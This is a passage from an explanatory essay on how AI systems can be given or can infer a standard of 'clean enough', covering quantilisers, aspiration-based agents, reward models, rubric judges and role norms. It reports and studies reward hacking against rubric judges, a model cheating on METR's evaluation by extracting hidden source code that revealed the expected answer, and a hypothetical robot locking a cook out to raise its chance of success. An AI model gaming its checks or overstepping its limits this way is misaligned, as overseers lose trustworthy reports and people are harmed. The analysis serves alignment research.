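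The guarantee also gets weaker if the robot quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.1, a sequence of three actions can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was among human cleaners. Ana could avoid this by having the robot choose a plan for the whole morning at once, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps.

Finally, someone has to choose q. If the base behaviour has an expected cost of 0.1 and Ana will tolerate an expected cost of 1, then q must be at least 0.1. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the base behaviour's expected cost or decide how much to tolerate. The hardest costs to estimate are those of rare disasters, which may never have appeared in the records.

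### Aiming at a range

Another approach does not assume that a higher score is better. SatisfIA, a project of about fifteen volunteers led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are desired ranges, which it calls aspirations. A system that manages the climate, for example, might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Such goals are usually easier to meet than a goal of maximising something, so the agent has some freedom in how it meets them. Heitzig's team wants to use that freedom to make the agent safer.

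SatisfIA distinguishes its approach from satisficing, in which an agent still has a function on which more is better but stops before reaching the maximum. The project avoids such functions because of Goodhart's law, that a measure usually stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aiming for a range doesn't completely escape this problem, since a robot can get its crumb count into any range by brushing crumbs behind the toaster, but the robot gains nothing from pushing the count beyond the range.

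An agent can aim at an average without maximising anything. Suppose Ana wants 30 crumbs at noon on average, and the robot could produce any average between 0 (by sterilising the worktop) and 300 (by doing nothing). It can always hit a target between these extremes by choosing between them at random. Here it would sterilise the worktop with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1, because

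0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 300 = 30.

This would be a bad way to clean a kitchen. The robot could reach the same average, about 30 crumbs, by wiping thoroughly with probability ⅔, which leaves about 20, and lightly with probability ⅓, which leaves about 50. In a longer task, it can repeat the procedure at each step and adjust the target for what remains. If its model of the kitchen is accurate and the target was achievable at the start, the average will match the target.

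Both methods meet the aspiration, so the robot needs the safety criteria as a reason to choose the second. For example, Ana might want the robot to avoid extreme actions, or to change as little as possible besides the worktop.

These criteria have to be applied carefully. A robot that avoids extreme actions by doing very little each day may have to scrub at full power on the last day to meet its target. And if the robot picks whichever plan has the least impact, it is a maximiser again, with all the problems that Yudkowsky found in measures of impact. It may be safer to use the criteria only to rule out the worst plans and then choose at random from the rest.

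Bostrom's objection to exact targets doesn't apply directly to an agent like this. His paperclip maker keeps checking because it maximises the probability of having met its target. Ana could instead give her robot a target range for that probability, such as 0.90 to 0.97. Wiping once falls within the range, but wiping three times behind a locked door raises the probability to 0.999, which is too high. The robot therefore has no reason to keep improving its chances.

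The upper limit doesn't fully protect the cook, though. The robot could lock her out and then wipe so carelessly that the probability of the worktop being clean enough falls to 0.95. It has no reason to do this, but the range allows it, so Ana still depends on the safety criteria.

SatisfIA develops its algorithms mostly with formal proofs and simulations in small test environments. Its designs suit systems in which engineers can write the rule for choosing actions. Language models learn their behaviour in training, so engineers have to introduce a cut-off in some other way.

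### A cut-off for harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) adds cut-offs to a language model as it writes a response. The paper cites Simon and argues that people often pursue one main aim and only need their other aims to reach an acceptable level. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a cut-off on average. The scores come from reward models, which are separate models trained to rate responses.

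The model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, SITAlign takes the ten most likely next tokens and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished response would be with each of them. With one cut-off, it then gives each token a probability proportional to

base probability × exp[(helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/b].

The number λ is the weight on harmlessness. In the ideal version of the method, λ is zero if expected harmlessness is already above the cut-off, and otherwise just large enough to raise it to the cut-off. The number b controls how far the model can move from its usual behaviour. This is loosely similar to quantilisation, but it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a particular response can become.

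To choose the cut-off, the researchers had a small model, Zephyr-7B, write 20 responses to each of a set of prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored each response from −36 to 0, with higher scores for more harmless responses. The researchers divided this scale into six equal bands and had GPT-4 judge how many responses in each band were harmless. They set the cut-off at −12 because GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses in the top two bands, which cover scores of −12 or more, to be harmless.

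The main tests compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers set the cut-offs so that GPT-4 would judge SITAlign's responses at least as good as a baseline model's about half the time on the secondary standard. With a cut-off for harmlessness, SITAlign did 22.3% better than multi-objective decoding on helpfulness, and with a cut-off for humour it did about 10% better. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness and humour themselves. This is what we would expect if one method ignores further gains in harmlessness past a certain point and the other doesn't, so the comparison favours SITAlign only if the cut-off is in the right place.

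Raising the harmlessness cut-off made the responses more harmless and less helpful, but the gain in harmlessness levelled off at higher cut-offs. The paper takes this as evidence that people need only a sufficient level of harmlessness. But GPT-4 judged the responses, so the levelling off could also mean that GPT-4 failed to detect further improvements.

Harmlessness is also a harder case for satisficing than keeping a worktop clean. GPT-4 judged up to a tenth of the responses above the cut-off to be harmful, and a cut-off for the average lets some responses fall below it. Ana can tolerate a worktop that is occasionally too dirty, but someone who runs a chatbot for millions of people may not be able to tolerate even one seriously harmful answer in ten thousand.

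The experiments also don't show whether a cut-off prevents anything like the locked door. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces the damage that maximising an imperfect reward can do. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and they were writing text rather than acting in the world.

### Who sets the cut-off

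According to *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, finding a suitable cut-off for a given reward model is not especially hard in practice. That is plausible if there is already a way to tell harmless responses from harmful ones, and the researchers used GPT-4 for this. But the cut-off of −12 has meaning only for the reward model that produced the scores, so someone would have to find a new cut-off for a different reward model.

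Ana's robot needs two cut-offs, one for the number of crumbs and one for the probability of success. People rarely think about the second. If Ana asks a flatmate to have the kitchen clean enough by noon, neither of them mentions how sure he should be of succeeding. Her standard for certainty is as vague as her standard for crumbs. It also varies with what is being cleaned, since she would want to be much surer that the robot had removed traces of raw chicken than that it had removed crumbs.

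*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong. It includes a version of the quantiliser that chooses among options above a threshold. The designer has to supply this cut-off, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adjust it through experience.

Simon's rule of raising the aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find could be dangerous in a very capable robot. People soon reach the point where better options are hard to find, but the robot would find almost every cut-off easy to reach. It would raise its cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 and then to 0.99, and at 0.999 it would lock the door. Ana could let the robot lower its cut-off when the kitchen is unusually dirty, but she would have to set the upper limit herself.

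## Measuring or teaching "clean enough" to a machine

A cut-off of 30 crumbs is no use to a robot that can't tell how dirty the worktop is. Ana could give her robot something to measure, show it some worktops she accepts and some she rejects, or write a list of criteria for a language model to check.

### Sensors and finished chores

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built a robot that inspects floors. SUTD's *How robots can tell how clean is ‘clean’* (2021) describes how the robot presses white adhesive tape onto the floor and compares photographs of the tape taken before and after. The more the photographs differ, the dirtier the floor. The robot then gives the whole area a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for cleaner floors.

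The score covers only dirt that sticks to tape and shows up in a photograph. It leaves out smells and microbes, which the team hopes to add, so a floor with traces of raw chicken could score well. The robot also mistook changes in floor texture for dirt. Semi-outdoor floors scored lower than indoor ones, which SUTD attributes to the tape lifting less dust from coarse surfaces. But less dust on the tape should make a floor look cleaner, so it is hard to know what the score means on a rough floor. Even with a perfect measure of cleanliness, Ana would still have to decide whether 80 is clean enough for pastry.

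Some benchmarks for household robots define the finished chore instead. The designers of BEHAVIOR, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021), defined 100 chores in a logical language and built them in simulated homes. A definition could require, for example, that every plate is in a cupboard and no stain is left on the worktop. A simulator can check this exactly because it can store each stain as present or absent, but a real worktop has faint marks that may or may not count as stains. Stanford HAI lists knowing how to "detect and declare a countertop 'clean'" among the things that make the chore hard for a robot.

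Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CleanUpBench*, score robots that sweep up debris and pick up objects in simulated rooms. Half of the main score is usually the share of debris swept and half the share of objects picked up. A robot that sweeps 8 of 10 piles of dust and picks up 1 of 2 toys therefore gets

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The benchmark scores each pile as either swept or not. It also measures how much of the floor the robot passed over, even where no dirt came off, and how much it passed over more than once. It counts repeat sweeping as waste, although a sticky patch may need it.

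### A robot that never stops wiping

In *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy*, Liu, Kang and Ha (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to wipe tables of different shapes. The arm had to move between set points on the table while pressing down with about 60 newtons of force. Their first reward function gave the robot a small reward for every step of good wiping and a larger one for finishing.

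This looks sensible, but it gives the robot two ways to go wrong. It can wipe well forever and never finish, or it can rush to the end and wipe badly. Let q be the most it can earn for the quality of a single step, and F the reward for finishing. Suppose each reward loses 1% of its value for every step the robot has to wait, which is the discount that the paper's figures imply. Wiping forever is then worth

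q + 0.99q + 0.99²q + … = 100q.

A robot that finishes gets F but gives up all later rewards for quality, which are worth 99q at that moment. F therefore has to be well above 99q, or the robot will never finish. But the larger F is, the more the robot gains by collecting it early. Liu and colleagues compare a careful robot that takes 200 steps with a careless one that takes a single step. For the careful robot to get more reward, F has to be well below a limit of about 99q to 101q, depending on how badly the careless robot wipes. No value of F meets both conditions.

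They solved this by limiting the total reward for quality. They drew rings around each point on the table and rewarded good wiping once per ring instead of at every step. After the robot passes through all the rings, more wiping brings no further reward, so even a small F is enough to make it finish.

| Reward | Runs finished | Average steps | Error in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 38 | 267 |
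| Bounded | 92% | 29 | 333 |
| Bounded, with a language model adjusting the weights | 98% | 25 | 243 |

The bound fixed the endless wiping but made the pressure less accurate, until the researchers also let a language model adjust the weights during training. The robot never senses dirt, though, so it would wipe a clean table and a dirty one in the same way and stop at the same point.

### What happens to the things a measure omits

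The dirt score, the benchmarks and the wiping reward are all *proxies*, meaning measurable quantities used in place of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps improving a proxy will eventually make its owner worse off. They assume the following:

- The owner cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better for her.
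- Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep increasing together.
- The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and more of any of those always raises the score.
- The robot eventually pushes the score as high as it can go.

Suppose Ana cares about her worktop and her floor, and the cleanliness of each equals the square root of the minutes the robot spends on it. Her utility is the sum of the two cleanliness values. The robot has 50 minutes and starts by spending nearly all of them on the floor. Ana then rewards it only for the worktop's cleanliness.

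| Minutes on worktop | Minutes on floor | Proxy | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 8 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 49 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

At first the proxy works well. But as long as the floor gets any time, the robot can raise its score by moving some of that time to the worktop. It can stop shifting time only once the floor gets none, and by then Ana is worse off than when she started.

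How much she loses depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Suppose that, for some level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Among the possible states that reach the level, one has the highest proxy score. Taking a little from an omitted attribute and giving it to one the proxy covers would raise that score. The highest scores therefore belong to states below the level, and a robot that fully optimises the proxy ends up there. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, this is true of every level, however low, and whatever method of optimisation the robot uses. Ana's floor can only get as dirty as neglect makes it, but a robot that could also sell her fridge to buy more cloths could do her much more harm.

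The theorem doesn't directly cover a goal like "at most 30 crumbs". If Ana only wants the worktop clean enough, a cleaner one isn't always better for her. A robot that scores 1 for reaching the cut-off can't raise its score by cleaning further, so it has no reason to take more time from the floor. Under uncertainty, however, the probability of reaching the cut-off can keep rising. That is why a robot that maximised this probability locked the cook out, since the proxy didn't include her morning as an attribute.

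Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work if returns don't increase. One is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any rise in the score is also a rise in Ana's utility. They admit that this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. This remedy can also leave the robot with nothing to do. In the example, the floor already takes 49 of the 50 minutes, so the robot couldn't spend any more time on the worktop.

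Ana could instead check the kitchen regularly and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot might ruin the floor for a tiny gain on the worktop, she can be sure of losing nothing only by switching it off immediately. But if it never wastes resources, she can reward whichever attributes would then benefit most from extra effort. Here she would reward the worktop until both surfaces get 25 minutes, then stop the robot. This requires the robot to change things slowly enough for her to react, and not to interfere when she does.

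Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, Ana rewards only the attributes that would benefit most and least from extra effort, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. This eventually leads to the best possible state. But to choose those attributes, she has to know how much she cares about everything in the kitchen, including whatever she found too hard to write into the proxy.

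### Labels and comparisons

Perhaps Ana could teach a machine her standard without describing it. She could label photographs of worktops as "clean enough" or "not clean enough" and train a model to predict her labels. She would pass a worktop with ten crumbs and fail one with 100. With 40 crumbs she has no definite answer, but she still has to choose one of the two labels.

If she labels only one such photograph, the model learns to reproduce an arbitrary choice. If she labels many and says yes to half of them, the model will predict "clean enough" with a probability of 0.5. It would learn the same number if two people with different standards had labelled the photographs, or if half of the photographs showed a stain that the model couldn't detect, because the labels don't record why the answers varied.

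Leaving out the borderline photographs doesn't help much, because the clear cases fit many different cut-offs. A third label, "can't say", would at least record which cases Ana found borderline, although it would need boundaries of its own.

Developers of language models often use comparisons instead. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. A common formula for the probability that Ana picks worktop A over worktop B is

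1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If she picks a worktop with 5 crumbs over one with 10 about 73% of the time, the scores differ by 1. They could be 2 and 1, or −7 and −8, because only the difference affects her choices. The comparisons therefore don't reveal whether either worktop is clean enough.

A forced choice can also turn a binary goal into a comparative one. Ana may be happy with both worktops and still pick the one with 5 crumbs, because she has to pick something. The reward model then learns that fewer crumbs are better, all the way down to zero.

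Gaps in Ana's preferences cause a similar problem. If she has no view on whether a greasy hob is worse than a sticky floor, she may pick each half the time, and the model will give them equal scores. It will then predict that she will pick a slightly less greasy hob over the sticky floor more than half the time, though she may still have no view. Developers could reduce both problems by letting people answer "both are fine" or "I can't compare them".

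Errors in a learned reward matter more the harder a developer optimises it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the usual kind of training, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

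original probability × e^(r(y)/λ).

If the reward model overrates one answer by 1 point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one are 2.7 times too high when λ = 1 and 148 times too high when λ = 0.2.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging the scores of several reward models brings the result closer to what the correct reward would have produced. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many would roughly halve it. But averaging removes only errors that cancel out. If every model were trained on forced choices between acceptable worktops, they would all score the cleaner one higher, and averaging would not correct this.

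### Criteria for a language model to check

Ana could write her standard as a list, with criteria such as "the hob has no visible grease" and "the floor isn't sticky". Developers use lists like this, called rubrics, to train language models on tasks that have no single right answer. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Each criterion can be as vague as "clean enough", so the judge still has to give a yes or no in borderline cases.

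Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable the judges are by comparing several of them with the majority vote of three stronger models.

| Judge | Agreement on medical answers | Agreement on science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

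These figures measure agreement with other language models, not with people. When compared with human graders, the three stronger models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure called macro-F1. Those scores are in the range that human graders reach with each other.

A judge that is usually right can become much less reliable once another model trains against it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and measured the share of these verdicts that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

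The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They passed criteria that an answer only partly met, credited an answer with claims it never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. In Ana's kitchen, the first kind of mistake would be passing "the hob and the oven door are clean" when only the hob is.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign that training had gone on long enough. They had the trained model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. That likelihood rises while the model is still learning what the criteria require. It peaked within 100 steps of the point at which the stronger models rated the answers highest. Under the weak judge, the training score did not help find that point, because it kept rising almost to the end.

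A better judge can't make up for a poor list of criteria. Even after training with the stronger judge, the trained model was preferred only when the models grading the answers used the criteria. Without them, they preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes lists written by language models that omit something essential, so that poor answers can earn full reward. This is the problem of omitted attributes again, with a list as the proxy. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a milder case, where training improved style, phrasing and format the most but left some criteria about content and facts unresolved.

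The judge's biases also affect what a model learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that attest to their own quality. A model can learn to produce more of whatever the judge is biased towards, whereas noise doesn't consistently favour any kind of answer. A cleaning robot, for example, might learn to leave a note saying that it has checked the kitchen thoroughly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't optimise against one fixed list.

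### Why adding up the criteria fails

Suppose Ana's list has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the chopping board has no raw chicken juice on it. A robot that leaves the juice but meets the other nine scores 0.9. A robot that cleans the board but doesn't fold the tea towel or straighten the chairs scores 0.8, though Ana would much prefer that kitchen.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same problem in medical advice. Training a small model on a weighted sum of criteria raised its score on a medical benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, that test whether the answer gets the important decision right. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

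The paper attributes the problem to summing the criteria, which rewards meeting easy ones as readily as hard ones. To check this before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the doctors' criteria, so length was not the main problem.

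Changing how the criteria combined did help. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Their full method also adds a warning to each group, such as that the answer must not delay urgent care. An answer that violates the warning gets no credit for that group, however good the rest is. The full method raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. But the untrained model had done well on those criteria by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the benchmark asked for.

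The grouping works like Simon's rule of giving each attribute its own cut-off. It also makes borderline verdicts more important. If a judge recognises that a kitchen meets a criterion 92% of the time, independently for each criterion, a kitchen that meets all five criteria in a group would pass only about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). The paper's method may avoid some of these errors because the judge gives one verdict on the whole group, but that verdict still has to be yes or no.

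The damage also varied by field. In medicine, judges who saw no criteria preferred the untrained model, but in writing and dialogue they preferred the trained one. Perhaps a missing detail matters less in a story than in advice about a sick baby.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the best-measured case of "good enough". Programmers write automated tests that a program either passes or fails, while a project's maintainers decide whether a proposed change is good enough to merge. Researchers can therefore compare test results, a measurable proxy, with the maintainers' judgement.

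METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none could be merged as it was. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, while three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing a solution that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a task from scratch.

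In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them who had written what. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated one.

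METR based that adjustment on 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about borderline cases, where a small difference in judgement decides whether a change is accepted. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. This corrects the average, but doesn't show which rejected changes were borderline.

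The gap doesn't seem to depend on where the maintainers drew the line. METR got very similar results when it counted every change rated more than 80% of the way there as a success. METR does not describe the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

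Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other solutions that work. A test for a clean kitchen that required a blue cloth on the rail would fail Ana for using a green one. METR found such an error in only one of 27 issues it checked, but that is a small sample.

### Whether cheating counts

A model that cheats can pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from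 GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It thinks the model's abilities are not far beyond those of the best existing systems, judging from other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

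Anyone who counts cheating as failure also has to decide what counts as cheating. If Ana's robot gets down to 30 crumbs by brushing the rest behind the toaster, she would probably call that cheating, even though she never mentioned the toaster. If it puts a bread board over the last ten crumbs, and the board belongs on the worktop anyway, she might not know whether that is cheating. METR thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so Ana might get better results by telling the robot that the crumbs have to go in the bin.

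## Leaving the standard to the AI's judgement

Most people who hire a cleaner never define "clean enough" and leave the cleaner to work out what they mean. Ana could do the same with her robot. She could tell it to get the kitchen clean enough to cook in, without giving it a crumb count or a list of criteria, and rely on it to apply those words as a competent person would. The robot would then have to fill in whatever her instruction leaves out.

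### How people fill the gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied this problem between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply their work to AI. They start from the ideal of a *complete contingent contract*, which would specify what a worker gets for every possible action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall far short of this, for several reasons:

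- Nobody can think of everything that might happen.
- Working out and writing down the terms takes effort, and at some point more terms aren't worth it.
- Some terms are useless because no court could check whether the worker kept to them, or because nobody can describe them unambiguously.
- The parties may prefer to settle some questions later, when they know more, or to leave them to a judge.

Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. In one example, a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Presumably neither side meant that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

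Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and they call these errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person paid on the same terms would walk around it, because her contract also has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, and she will probably feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her. For example, nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out.

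Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a programmer can no more write all the implied terms into the reward than write a complete contract, because the right action varies so much with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The robot therefore has to predict whether the people around it would condemn an action in its context, and weigh that condemnation against the action, much as people do when they feel guilt.

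The first ability seemed remote in 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about social norms from text, and Ana would probably learn from most of them that a cleaner shouldn't lock the cook out of the kitchen. The second ability doesn't follow from the first. In the earlier example, locking the door raised the robot's chance of success by 0.049, so a robot that correctly predicts everyone's disapproval but subtracts only 0.01 for it would still lock the door.

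Implied terms are also better at ruling out side effects, such as broken vases, than at defining "clean enough". Custom settles that a cleaner shouldn't break things. It probably also settles that five crumbs are few enough and 500 are too many, but not whether 40 are too many. So a robot that reads social norms well would avoid most of the side effects that Ana forgot to mention, but it still wouldn't know exactly when to stop wiping.

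Ana may have a reason to keep her instruction vague even if she could make part of it precise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can therefore work better than a bonus tied to the measurable tasks. Ana's robot similarly neglected the floor when she rewarded it only for the worktop.

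### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop a similar idea into a general proposal for AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers usually try to make an AI satisfy people's preferences, which they represent as a reward function.
2. Even one person's values may not fit on a single scale, so learning a reward from her behaviour is suitable only for narrow tasks in which she is willing to trade them off.
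3. Her preferences also depend on the context and change over time. When they conflict, it is unclear which of them an AI should satisfy.
4. Expected utility theory can't fill this gap, because it doesn't say which preferences are acceptable.
5. An AI should instead meet the standards that are appropriate to its social role. For a tool with a narrow job, these are the standards of that job. For a general assistant, they are those of a good assistant.

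They add that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

Cleaning a kitchen illustrates the third step. At six o'clock Ana wants the kitchen spotless because her mother is coming, but at nine she wants the robot to stop making noise. A system that tries to satisfy her preferences has to decide which one counts. A good cleaner knows that clients can change their minds, so she stops at nine. The cleaner's role also covers things Ana has never formed a preference about. A good cleaner doesn't read the letters on the worktop or throw away a flatmate's leftovers, and she tells Ana if she breaks a glass.

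The fifth step is less well supported, since problems with preferences don't show that roles will work better. Part of being a good cleaner is finding out how each client likes her kitchen, so the robot still has to learn what Ana prefers. The role determines how much weight the robot should give her preferences and when it should disregard them, for instance if she asks it to pour bleach on her flatmate's plants.

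Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects that the norms of a role can conflict, with nothing to settle which matters more. For example, a good cleaner is thorough but also doesn't take all day. The norms are vague too, because "thorough" has borderline cases just as "clean enough" does. The role therefore doesn't give Ana a sharp standard.

But a role can be useful without settling every case. Vague norms still rule out the locked door, and many roles have norms for cases that the other norms leave open. A cleaner who finds an unlabelled jar at the back of the fridge leaves it there or asks about it. A norm like this doesn't settle whether 40 crumbs are few enough, but it gives the robot something acceptable to do when it can't tell.

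Developers can try to teach a model such norms by writing them down as general principles. Wang discusses *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a language model to follow a list of principles in ordinary language. Wang thinks this doesn't help with hard choices, because the training still combines the different aims into a single reward. The model learns one balance between them and applies it everywhere, even where people would say that no particular balance is correct.

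### Recognising a hard choice

The robot can get stuck in two ways. It may face a borderline case of "clean enough", such as a worktop with 40 crumbs. Or it may have 20 minutes left, enough to scrub the hob or mop the floor but not both, and Ana may have no view on which would be better. Philosophers call a choice like this *hard* if neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Wang leaves open whether hard choices are a form of vagueness, which depends partly on which theory of vagueness is right.

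Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz link approaches to AI safety to three theories of vagueness, and they want developers and the people affected to deliberate about unclear standards. That makes sense for questions that arise in thousands of kitchens, but it is less help to a robot that has 20 minutes left to clean a kitchen.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the machine should hand such a choice to a person. In a passage Wang quotes, she complains that current technology "makes no room for hard choices", even when it allows for uncertainty. She and Wang both think people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, moving from no preference to a preference without learning anything new about the options.

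Wang agrees that current AI agents can't deal with hard choices but criticises how Chang argues for this. Wang says Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, explain what goes wrong if they miss a hard choice, or propose a way to build one that wouldn't miss them. Stopping to ask is also impractical when decisions have to be fast. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

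Chang's advice also requires a machine that can recognise a hard choice, and Wang argues that the usual designs can't. If an agent gives each option a single number, one option always scores higher or they tie, so no choice ever looks hard. Another common method rejects an option only if another beats it on every count. This would keep both the hob and the floor, but it would also keep many pairs that people choose between easily. In Wang's example, it keeps both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because only the second option provides cake.

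Wang's tentative solution uses a model of hard choices by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent has a panel of reward functions, much like the set that represented Ana's incomplete preferences between kitchens. Each weights the agent's aims in a permissible way, and a choice is hard if they disagree. Suppose that the panel again has one function that counts the hob double and one that counts the floor double:

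| Plan | Hob | Floor | Hob counts double | Floor counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Scrub the hob | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Scrub the hob with a better degreaser | 9 | 4 | 22 | 17 |
| Scrub the hob and mop most of the floor | 8 | 7 | 23 | 22 |

The functions rank mopping the floor and scrubbing the hob differently, and they still do if the robot has a better degreaser. We would expect this of a hard choice, which, unlike a tie, isn't settled by a slight improvement to one option. Only the last plan scores higher than mopping the floor on both functions.

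The same design works for crumbs, with the supervaluationists' forty cut-offs as the panel. But Ana has to decide which cut-offs or weightings belong on the panel, and the line between those that belong and those that don't is as vague as her original standard. Wang presents the design as a conceptual exploration and says it would probably be slower and more expensive than using a single function.

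Language models complicate the argument because they can call a choice hard. Wang replies that such a model is predicting what people tend to write, not weighing the options itself. That may be true, but Ana's robot only needs to predict that she would find the choice hard. Wang doubts that a model could learn to do this reliably, because records of people's choices rarely show whether someone had a preference, was indifferent or just picked.

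Even a robot that recognises a hard choice doesn't always have to ask. Wang contrasts choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where picking at random is fine, with the choice a student of Jean-Paul Sartre faced between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Ana's choice between hob and floor is more like the holiday. If the robot tosses a coin and tells her which it cleaned, she has little reason to complain.

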